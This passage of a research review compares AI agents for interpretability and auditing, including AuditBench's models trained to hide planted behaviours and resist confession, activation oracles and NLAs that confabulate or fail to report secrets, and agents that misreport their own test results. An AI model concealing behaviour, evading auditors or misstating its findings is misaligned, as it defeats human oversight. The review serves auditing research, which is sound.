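A simple script beat both systems by trying several explanation strategies on each feature and keeping whichever scored highest. Some of its lead may be luck, since the highest of several noisy scores will usually look better than a single score. But the agent was also searching for a high score, and the script did this with fewer resources and without losing track of earlier results. When the only goal is a score that software can compute, an agent may add little to a loop that tries options and keeps the best.

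Parkhamchuk and Payne thought the agent's explanations were shorter and easier to read than Delphi's. They also describe individual cases where the agent corrected a Delphi error, such as a feature that Delphi had tied to the preposition "on" but that responds to nouns about television. Checking the agent's explanations by hand against the same five criteria would be a better comparison than these examples or the scores.

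They also did not test the most autonomous kind of assistant. They decided against a notebook because of cost and debugging problems, and because they wanted readable transcripts, which separate tool calls provide. The tie they found is therefore between a single-pass labeller and a constrained agent running on a small model.

### An agent that appears to win

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando reached a more favourable result in May 2026 with InterpAgent. They had a model write a one-shot label for each feature from strongly activating passages, then revise the explanation up to four times, testing it in each round on matched sentences that should and shouldn't activate the feature. They ranked the original label and the revisions on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, a model's judgement of the explanation, and the difference in activation between the two groups of sentences.

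| Model | Features | One-shot label ranked first | A revision ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently improves on one-shot labels, and more so with stronger models. However, their count favors the agent because one original label competes against up to four revisions. If all five were equally good and differed only by chance, a revision would come first 80% of the time. Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini is well below it. With Gemini, each of the five candidates won roughly a fifth of the features. The 80% benchmark is rough because revisions resemble one another, and four near-copies would win closer to half the time than 80%. Still, the win rates don't show whether revisions win because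 they are better or because there are more of them. Comparing only the final revision with the original, on passages that influenced neither, would test this.

Some of the individual revisions are convincing. A one-shot label described one feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent noticed that the activating text was informal French, which anyone can confirm by reading it. For another feature, explanations about code and about scientific writing were both well supported, and the agent reported both instead of choosing one, a step that Delphi lacks.

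When InterpAgent searched a small transformer trained on Python code, it found two of four neurons that other researchers had identified by hand. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say the manual work took about a day and the agent took under two minutes. One of the missed neurons responds to both single and double quotation marks, so a search for neurons that tell them apart was bound to miss it. The agent runs this search by calling a fixed statistical procedure, as a researcher would run a script.

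### Circuits with known answers

SAE features have no known correct explanations to check an agent's answers against. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided this problem by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out short programs. Each program shows what the parts of its circuit do. In one transformer, the first layer detects whether a token is "x", and an attention head in the second layer computes the fraction of tokens so far that have been "x". The benchmark has 163 components, and the agent has to explain each one and infer each transformer's overall task.

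The agent HyVE writes and runs Python but follows a set order. It observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal with an intervention such as activation patching. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times. At the end, it assigns each component one of five role tags and describes the task.

| Model running HyVE | Correct tags | Correct task descriptions | Code runs without errors |
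|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common tag would be right for 44% of components, so the tags are informative but imperfect. Khan and colleagues also ran a version of HyVE that accepted its first hypothesis without testing it. The share of correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini and from 75% to 65% with Claude, but only from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4, whose test code failed about half the time. It barely changed with Qwen. This comparison is the best evidence in these studies that repeatedly forming and testing hypotheses helps, because the model and the circuits stay the same and the correct answers come from a known program.

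HyVE probably gained from its loop where the Haiku agent didn't because HyVE had no score to optimize. It could check a hypothesis only by intervening on the network, and it didn't see the list of tags until it had finished its experiments. The circuits were also easier to explain than SAE features, since each component was built to do one definite job.

Results on a natural model were less orderly. Khan and colleagues gave HyVE a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's explanations correct and the other two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had described the small circuits' tasks best, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Ten components is a small sample, but the reversal is a reason not to choose a model for real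 work by its rank on toy circuits.

### Structured agents against a general coding agent

Parkhamchuk and Payne did not include a comparison with a general agent free to choose its own method, but two other studies did. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 31 of the small circuits, using the same underlying model and the same information for both. Each described the task correctly 77% of the time. HyVE did better at assigning role tags and describing the components.

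Claude Code carried out a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A correct task description is therefore weak evidence that an agent has interpreted the model. This also applies to HyVE's descriptions, because its instructions tell it to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found.

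*From Input to Output* gives a similar comparison for SAE features, using DAFI, an agent that handles both inputs and outputs. An explanation gets a high input score when sentences that fit it activate the feature and sentences that nearly fit don't. The output score measures how well the explanation matches the words that become more or less likely when DAFI amplifies the feature. SAGE is an earlier agent that handles only inputs, and Token Change is a simple method that handles only outputs.

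| System | Features | Input score | Output score | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Change | 100 | – | 27.8% | 5,000 |
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | 0.8 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 0.76 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 13.3 million |

DAFI leads Token Change by 39 points on output effects, which the Haiku agent neglected. An agent scored on output effects investigates them, which supports the view that Delphi's scores limited what the earlier agent tried more than its abilities did. However, DAFI revises its explanations using the same kind of scores that the table reports, so part of its lead may again come from optimizing for the test.

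Without a limit, Claude Code used about 17 times as many tokens as DAFI and did slightly better on inputs but worse on outputs. DAFI ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so some of the difference may come from the models, and 25 features is a small sample. Both comparisons still fit the guess that most of the gain comes from letting an assistant react to its results, and less from giving it complete freedom of method.

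These experiments barely test several advantages of autonomy. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and GPT-4o mini, which is even less capable, handled most of InterpAgent's features. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando expect better models to sharpen the agents' hypotheses, which is plausible, but their win rates can't confirm it. The networks under study were also small. They were Gemma-2-2B, toy transformers with about two components each, and an 8-billion-parameter model in which only one circuit was studied. Except in InterpAgent's searches, someone else had already picked the feature or circuit, so the agents couldn't benefit from choosing a better question.

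### What it costs to label a whole dictionary

Typical SAEs have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE*, and Paulo and colleagues worked with one of about 131,000. At the $0.39 to $1.70 per feature that Parkhamchuk and Payne paid, using an agent to label an SAE with 131,072 features would cost roughly $51,000 to $223,000. Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing labels in a single pass costs $200 per million features, or about $26 for the same SAE. For 1.5 million features, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives a cost of about $1,300 for Delphi with its cheaper scoring and about $200,000 for earlier methods.

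| Method | Cost per feature | Cost for 131,072 features |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi, labels only | $0.0002 | $26 |
| Delphi with cheaper scoring | $0.0009 | $114 |
| InterpAgent on GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $800 |
| Earlier methods on closed models | $0.13 | $17,000 |
| Haiku 4.5 agent | $0.39–$1.70 | $51,000–$223,000 |

The Haiku agent cost about 2,000 to 8,500 times as much as Delphi's labels, largely because it ran longer and used a more expensive model than the open one in Delphi's estimate. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used the same model for both methods and found that InterpAgent cost 34 times as much as a one-shot label. They project $0.12 per feature with GPT-5.4, or about $16,000 for the dictionary. That projection might be too low, since their projection for GPT-4o mini is only a third of the cost they measured.

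Prices have been falling quickly. For scoring alone, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports a cost of $931 per 100,000 features with a scorer priced at $0.042 per million input tokens, against an estimated $3,600 for a method using a Llama model. If token prices fell tenfold, the Haiku agent's bill would drop to between $5,000 and $22,000, which many research groups could afford, and Delphi's to under $3. The ratio between the two bills wouldn't change, so a group that wants only a searchable index would still have no financial reason to switch, but a group that wants more accurate explanations could pay for them more easily.

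Sending only the bad labels to an agent would save money whatever the agent's price. If 38% of the dictionary needed rework, that would cost about $19,000 to $85,000 at the original prices. But someone would have to find the bad labels first, and Delphi's scores are a poor way to do that, since its mistaken label for feature 11 scored 85.5%.

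## Experiments that give specialist tools to general agents

A group that sends Delphi's bad labels to an agent still uses the narrow assistant to run the job. A general agent can instead run the job and call a narrow assistant when it needs one. The assistant then stays in use only if it provides uplift, meaning the agent does better with it than without it.

### Searching for planted behaviours

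In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each hide one of 14 unwanted behaviours. They then measured how often an agent found the hidden behaviour with different tools. Some of the behaviours, such as excessive flattery, show up in ordinary replies, and others are biases that appear only on certain topics.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models to show each behaviour, two on example conversations and two on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. They then trained all four not to confess. They trained one model in each pair on rewritten replies that revealed nothing, and the other on such replies plus its own earlier confessions as examples of what to avoid. The second method produced models that were harder to investigate.

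The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, the same small model that Parkhamchuk and Payne used for their feature agent. It could always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each target in each of 13 configurations, which gave 896 runs per configuration. This is a lenient test, because the agent could succeed without knowing which of its ten guesses was right.

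| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prefilling or user sampling, operated by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

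The three techniques in the second row are black-box tools, which use only the target's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the target continues a piece of text without the usual chat formatting. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's reply, and user sampling makes the target write what a user would say next. None of the three helped when Haiku operated them itself, but they became the three best tools once a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and gave Haiku the results.

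Most of that gain came from the models trained on documents. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the easier of these models and 82.6% on the harder ones, probably because continuing a document resembles how they learned it. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat.

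White-box tools, which read or change the target's internals, had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues tested SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. The table gives the average change across all five.

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
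| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Some tools had large effects on particular targets that the averages don't show. For one bias on a policy topic, Haiku succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with SAE features and in 14 with an activation oracle. But two of the helper-based tools reached 15 of 16 on the same target without using its internals. Another behaviour appeared only with a particular group of users. No white-box tool helped find it, but user sampling with a helper found it in 15 of 16 runs on one target, because the model invented users from that group when made to write users' messages.

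### Why useful tools failed to help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues did not have the resources to do full agent runs for every design decision, so they developed the tools on 12 of the models with a test that needed fewer resources. It checked whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help Haiku. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes.

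Haiku often misused its tools or didn't use them at all. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, Haiku never called it. When Haiku could prefill the target's response, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway, which reveals nothing.

Noisy output also drew Haiku away from searches that would have worked. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as when it had chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which Haiku then investigated.

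Finally, Haiku could miss the right hypothesis even with relevant evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems. Its SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming tasks, but Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

The successful helpers dealt with the first cause by trying many inputs for Haiku. They are narrow assistants, since each one runs a single technique and leaves the investigation to Haiku. So a general agent gained most from a narrow aid, as Drexler might have predicted, although the aid had nothing to do with interpretability. Two things weaken this as evidence for narrow assistants. Haiku's token limit did not count tool output, so the helper gave it extra computation as well as better technique. A more capable agent could also write a hundred varied prompts without a helper, and Sheshadri and colleagues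 suggest that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

A better agent could not replace a white-box tool so easily, because reasoning about the transcript does not give it access to activations. The tool's usefulness depends on how much its output adds to what the agent can already see.

### Handing the output directly to a strong model

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a simple kind of hidden rule. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts, of which the true rule used one to four. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to give confident explanations based on the wrong facts.

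GPT-5.1 then saw ten of a model's decisions and, in some conditions, an interpretability tool's output on the same ten cases. It wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to new cases. Neither model had to decide when to use a tool, so the experiment could test whether the tool's output was informative without the problem of agents neglecting their tools.

Asking the target to explain itself worked at least as well as any white-box method when its explanations were correct. When they were missing or misleading, gradient-based tools, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing (which maps how features influence one another) gave no reliable benefit.

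Zhong and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on what any tool can add. Let *D* be the ten observed decisions, *V* the target's own explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the target's decision on it. If Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the listed information, then

0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

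The term *I* measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the predictor already knows. If *I* is zero, even a perfect agent gains nothing from the tool. The best predictor can't do worse with a tool than without it, because it can ignore a useless one. Gwern uses the same reasoning to prove that an agent can always act as a tool. Real agents can't always ignore a useless tool. For example, Haiku lost 13 points when it received honesty steering.

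The successful tools in *Pando* provided information about which facts affected the decision. The others mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values, which GPT-5.1 could read for itself. Zhong and colleagues ran an automated research loop, which tried 78 experiments in about 25 hours and found only modest improvements on the gradient tools. Most of the tools didn't help, even though the conditions favoured them. The targets were small models with artificial rules, so a gain of 3 to 5 points may not carry over to larger ones.

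### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy for white-box tools to find, since narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, one of the tools they tested, so they had little reason to want a negative result.

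The CHIVE pipeline runs a target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in one of 30 after Opus renamed them "a" and "b".

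Karvonen and colleagues turned such edits into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They kept only the claims whose edits had moved the rate by 50 points or more, which they labelled true, or by 15 or less, which they labelled false. A predictor agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 saw the conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also call one tool up to five times on the target's activations.

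The three tools were activation oracles, SAE features with their labels, and natural-language autoencoders (NLAs). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduced NLAs. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, and the reconstructor tries to recover *h* from *z* alone. Training the pair reduces the average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. Unlike an activation oracle, an NLA needs no question from the user. But its training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true.

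The scores below are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the chance that the agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The target model was Gemma-3-27B, and the test used 1,294 claims.

| Predictor agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
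|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool gave any agent uplift, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the target. They then varied the number of tool calls and the number of activations each call returned. Across these settings, the uplift for Opus 4.8 was between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero.

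They also tried to rule out poor use of the tools. Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, spent a night rewriting each tool's prompts and settings but produced no uplift. On short conversations, the team gave the agent the NLA's description of every token at once, so that it didn't have to choose where to look, but this didn't help either. In *AuditBench*, the tool-to-agent gap came partly from an agent that ignored or misused its tools. Here the agent used them and changed its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims as a result, but the new answers were no better overall.

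Most changes were towards predicting that the edit would make no difference. With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit did matter and rose from 74% to 81% where it didn't. The tools usually showed both what was being edited and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 true claims and found an explicit causal statement for only three in the NLA descriptions the agent had chosen to read. Weaker hints were common, but they mostly repeated what was visible in the conversation. Adding them to the agent's prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001.

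The same tool helped the agent in one case and misled it in another. In the first, Gemma misread a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization, and the agent had to predict whether it would make the same mistake without the surrounding code. The NLA's descriptions repeated the optimization idea and didn't mention the context, which suggested a memorised association. The agent correctly raised its probability from 0.25 to 0.72. In the second case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel that the user hadn't mentioned, having copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The agent had to predict whether changing that setting would remove the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the agent decided that the setting didn't matter and lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32. Changing the setting did remove the behaviour.

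The result covers only tools that read activations, so it doesn't show that interpretability tools in general fail to help agents. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because an agent that can intervene on the model comes close to running the experiment whose result it has to predict. Patching was the kind of test that helped HyVE explain small circuits, so the experiment left out the white-box tools with the best record on other tasks.

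The exclusion also shows what a general agent can do without a specialist. The investigator in CHIVE has no interpretability tools. It edits prompts, reruns the target and finds well-supported causes for about $1.90 per investigation. No narrow reader in these experiments did as much. For behaviour that someone can test by changing the prompt, the investigator is a serious competitor to the activation oracle.

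Some questions can't be tested this way. For example, no single prompt edit would tell an auditor whether a model silently suspected that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues accept that interpretability tools are most valuable for such questions. They defend their benchmark as a stand-in with known answers, since there is little reason to trust a tool on questions without known answers if it fails on questions that have them. The inference is fair, though it depends on how much the two kinds of question have in common.

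### Better oracles, and what they still get wrong

Developers might reply that the tools are young and improving. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reported strong results on auditing tasks such as uncovering secret knowledge. Bauer and colleagues have since raised the oracles' score on AObench, a benchmark they built for the purpose, from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The largest gain came from new training questions. A measure of how well oracles avoid inventing details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

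Bauer and colleagues also found that part of the problem was how people read the oracles' answers. Oracles built on Qwen often answer "no" whatever the question. When judging whether a model was being sycophantic, the original oracle was 50% accurate, the same as guessing. But scoring each item by how strongly the oracle leaned towards "yes" over "no" gave an AUROC of 0.83. An agent that reads only the oracle's one-word answer would miss this information.

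Repeated sampling is another easy improvement. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word that the target was hiding, it was right 46.6% of the time. Among cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time. Only 19.4% of cases met that threshold, so an auditor who relied on it would have no answer for the rest.

It isn't clear that these improvements would help an agent. Karvonen and colleagues trained more oracles for Qwen3-8B on synthetic data similar to Bauer's, and these gave no uplift over the released version, though this didn't test the full recipe. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and say that in many settings a person can reach the same insight by reading the model's written reasoning. They expect oracles to matter most for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down.

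Training an oracle on the model under audit can also backfire. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a word secret, then trained oracles on the copies' activations. These oracles were worse at reading the secret than an oracle trained on the original model. In the clearest condition, where the copies gave hints about the word, the oracle trained on the original model named the exact word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%.

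Bersia and Gaintseva could still detect the word in the oracle's activations, so the oracle had the information but didn't report it. One possible reason is that the oracle learns to treat a concept as background when it is present behind every training question but is never the answer. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller. The failure to report the word is a problem for audits, because a team that suspects a new model of hiding something might naturally train a fresh oracle on that model.

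NLA explanations also contain many invented claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledged this when they introduced the method, and advised users to look for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the explanations into separate claims and checked each against the text given to the target model. For all four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. The figure was 76.3% for the Gemma-3-27B NLA, which Karvonen and colleagues had given to their agents.

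The same explanations were still informative, since a model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. So a description can get names and details wrong while conveying the subject and direction of the text. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. This fits the training objective, because an invented detail that helps the reconstructor is rewarded as much as a true one. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to recover activations from noisy versions, guided by the explanation. It kept most of the explanations' usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported claims, but did not eliminate those claims.

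The 75% figure probably overstates how often NLAs are wrong about the model. Lek and colleagues could check claims only against the text, so a correct report that the model expected a test without saying so would count as unsupported. Nobody knows the correct answers against which to check such reports. *Why I'm excited about meta models for interpretability*, a forum post in favour of these tools, raises the same problem for activation oracles, which might give plausible but superficial explanations that nobody can check.

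### Where activation readers did help

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side. They gave NLAs to agents investigating a model that some of the same researchers had deliberately misaligned for an earlier study. These agents found the root cause more effectively than agents without NLAs, and could succeed without the data that had caused the misalignment, which earlier auditing agents had depended on.

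This involved a single planted model, and Anthropic was evaluating its own method. The result also fits Karvonen and colleagues' explanation for their own negative result. Narrow fine-tuning adds a concept to the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt. If a model has a secret word, an auditor can list the concepts active at the start of its reply and flag any that the conversation doesn't explain. Natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, which a strong agent has already read. On this view, activation readers should be good at detecting foreign concepts but poor at explaining ordinary mistakes.

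The NLAs also contributed to a real investigation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the team to faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with replies in the original language.

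Karvonen and colleagues doubt that anyone needed the NLA to think of the right causes. They wrote short descriptions of four behaviours from Fraser-Taliente's paper, left out the causes, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which both predate the paper, for five hypotheses each time. In every case, at least six of ten samples had the right cause among the first three guesses. The Russian replies were the hardest for Opus 4.5, which put the right cause first in three of ten samples. Four cases are very few, and people who knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, if a frontier model can usually guess the cause from the behaviour, an NLA saves the agent some time but doesn't give it a hypothesis it would have lacked.

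*How to train your model organism* (October 2026) tries to separate how much each white-box tool output reveals about a model's bias from how well the agent's investigation goes, two things that *AuditBench* mixed together. It uses models with biases planted in clinical tasks and an agent similar to the one in *AuditBench*. The agent uses two of its 15 turns for each white-box tool output. Its success with chat alone correlated at 0.79 with how readily the model put its bias into words, and the pattern was similar when it had white-box tools. An uplift measured on models with planted behaviours may therefore depend heavily on how the behaviour was planted.

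There would be a stronger reason to keep specialist readers if a weak model could be trained to interpret a more capable one. A research group could then audit a frontier model with a small system it trusts, even if general agents were better at most research. These experiments don't test whether a weak model can do this. Activation oracles and NLAs begin as copies of the model they read, so they are about as large as their targets. The agents that used such tools in *AuditBench* and CHIVE mostly came from newer and more capable families than the models they studied.

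The closest evidence comes from the other half of Karvonen's study. The team trained Qwen3-8B to predict which prompt edits would change its own behaviour, using data from about 22,000 investigations run by Opus. The small model came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 without special access to its own activations. Llama-3.1-8B did as well when trained on the same data about Qwen. A small specialist can therefore roughly match a frontier model at one narrow prediction task, at least about a model of its own size. But it learned from a far stronger investigator. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the only investigators available for a frontier model would be about as capable as it is, so they also had Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger open model, investigate itself. Training on the results improved its predictions too.

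## Tests of agents that run whole interpretability studies

General agents can replace narrow assistants only if they are also good at choosing what to test and interpreting the results. In most experiments so far, someone else had already picked the feature, circuit or claim to study. Two systems from late summer 2026 leave more of those choices to the agent.

### Finding one feature among 131,072

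In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), the agent gets a description, such as text in Portuguese, and has to find the feature that fits it best among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open chat model. This is the reverse of Delphi's task, which is to write a description of a given feature. The benchmark has 20 searches, covering languages, document types such as tax filings, and subjects such as drug dosing.

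The agent can write up to 64 texts per request. The software either lists the features that activate most strongly on them or reports the activations of candidate features that the agent names. The agent can make any number of requests before submitting one feature. It has no internet access and cannot steer the model.

Tan and colleagues then compare the submitted feature with a reference feature that experts chose using Neuronpedia. They use texts that the agent never saw. Some express the concept, some are easy to confuse with it (such as English text about Portuguese), and some are unrelated. Each submission gets three scores:

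- Rank = 100 · 2*r*ₑ / (*r* + *r*ₑ), where *r* and *r*ₑ are the average positions of the submitted feature and the expert's when all the features are ordered by activation on the concept texts. Equal positions score 100, and a feature twice as far down the list scores 67.
- Selectivity = 100 · max(0, 2·AUROC − 1), where the AUROC measures how well the feature's activation separates the concept texts from the others.
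- Steering = 100 · max(0, (*T* − *T*₀)/4), where *T* is how strongly the concept appears in the model's replies under steering, on a scale from 0 to 4. *T*₀ is the higher of the ratings without steering and with steering in a random direction.

| Chosen by | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
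| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 | 54.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

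The top three agents score within a point of one another, which is less than the variation between repeated runs for two of them, so their order means little. All ten agents score well below the experts. They are close to the experts on selectivity and furthest behind on steering, where the best agent scores 31.5 and the experts score 57.8.

The steering gap probably overstates how much worse the agents are. The agents could measure activations but not steering, so they had to guess which features would change the model's replies. Some of the expert features came from public steering presets, which people had presumably picked because they steer well. An agent with a steering tool might close part of the gap, though the Haiku feature agent seldom used the one it had.

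The transcripts show a more basic weakness, which is that agents sometimes disregard the results of their own tests. Opus 5 sensibly tested a candidate Portuguese feature on matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature failed, activating more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), but Opus 5 submitted it anyway and averaged 13.9 on that task. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms and wrote a patient history without any symptoms as a control. Its candidate activated at 70.25 on this text, but GLM-5.2 called the response negligible in its report.

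Agents sometimes read such evidence correctly. When Opus 5 was looking for a feature about cats, it tested a candidate on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The candidate activated on both, and more strongly on the first than on real sentences about cats, so Opus 5 concluded that it detected the letters "cat" and rejected it. A short script could have caught the Portuguese mistake by rejecting any feature that activates more on a control than on the target. The benchmark's ranking doesn't include such a fixed procedure, so it can't show how much of the agents' success depends on their freedom to choose their own tests.

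The scores also penalise some useful features. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that would have suited a researcher who wanted to make the model write Portuguese. It separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the expert's feature (88.8 against 85.0). But its activations were weak, which put it about 49 times further down the list, and its rank score was 3.97.

Agents' average scores rose with their models' general ability. Tan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.80 between these scores and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad capability measure. Interpretability teams can therefore expect new general models to improve feature searches without any development work of their own.

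### From a topic to a finished study

*SAEScientist-Bench* tells the agent which concept to look for. Mechanist, a system that Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, built at Zhejiang University and elsewhere, needs only a topic. An orchestrating program passes the work between four agents:

- The hypothesis agent proposes what to study, drawing on a database of about 13,000 works on AI mechanisms and another of 43 million papers from 26 fields.
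- The experiment agent picks data, models and methods, and runs the experiments. It has a library of 32 interpretability methods, each with code, instructions and notes on how it tends to fail.
- The verification agent checks that reported results come from completed experiments, and repeats supported findings with other methods, data or models.
- The iteration agent combines these checks with a review by GPT-5.4 and sends the study back for a new hypothesis or a new experiment if necessary.

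Wang and colleagues present four case studies. The first concerns subliminal learning, an effect discovered by other researchers in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. Mechanist trained a teacher model to give unsafe laboratory advice, then trained a student model on only the answers that passed a safety filter. The student chose unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions that combined text and images, compared with 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher.

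In the second study, Mechanist examined how models handle other people's beliefs. A prompt might say that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then ask either where it really is or where James thinks it is. In the small model Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head cut accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 86% to 34%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the factual questions from 78% to 21%. Switching off random heads had little effect.

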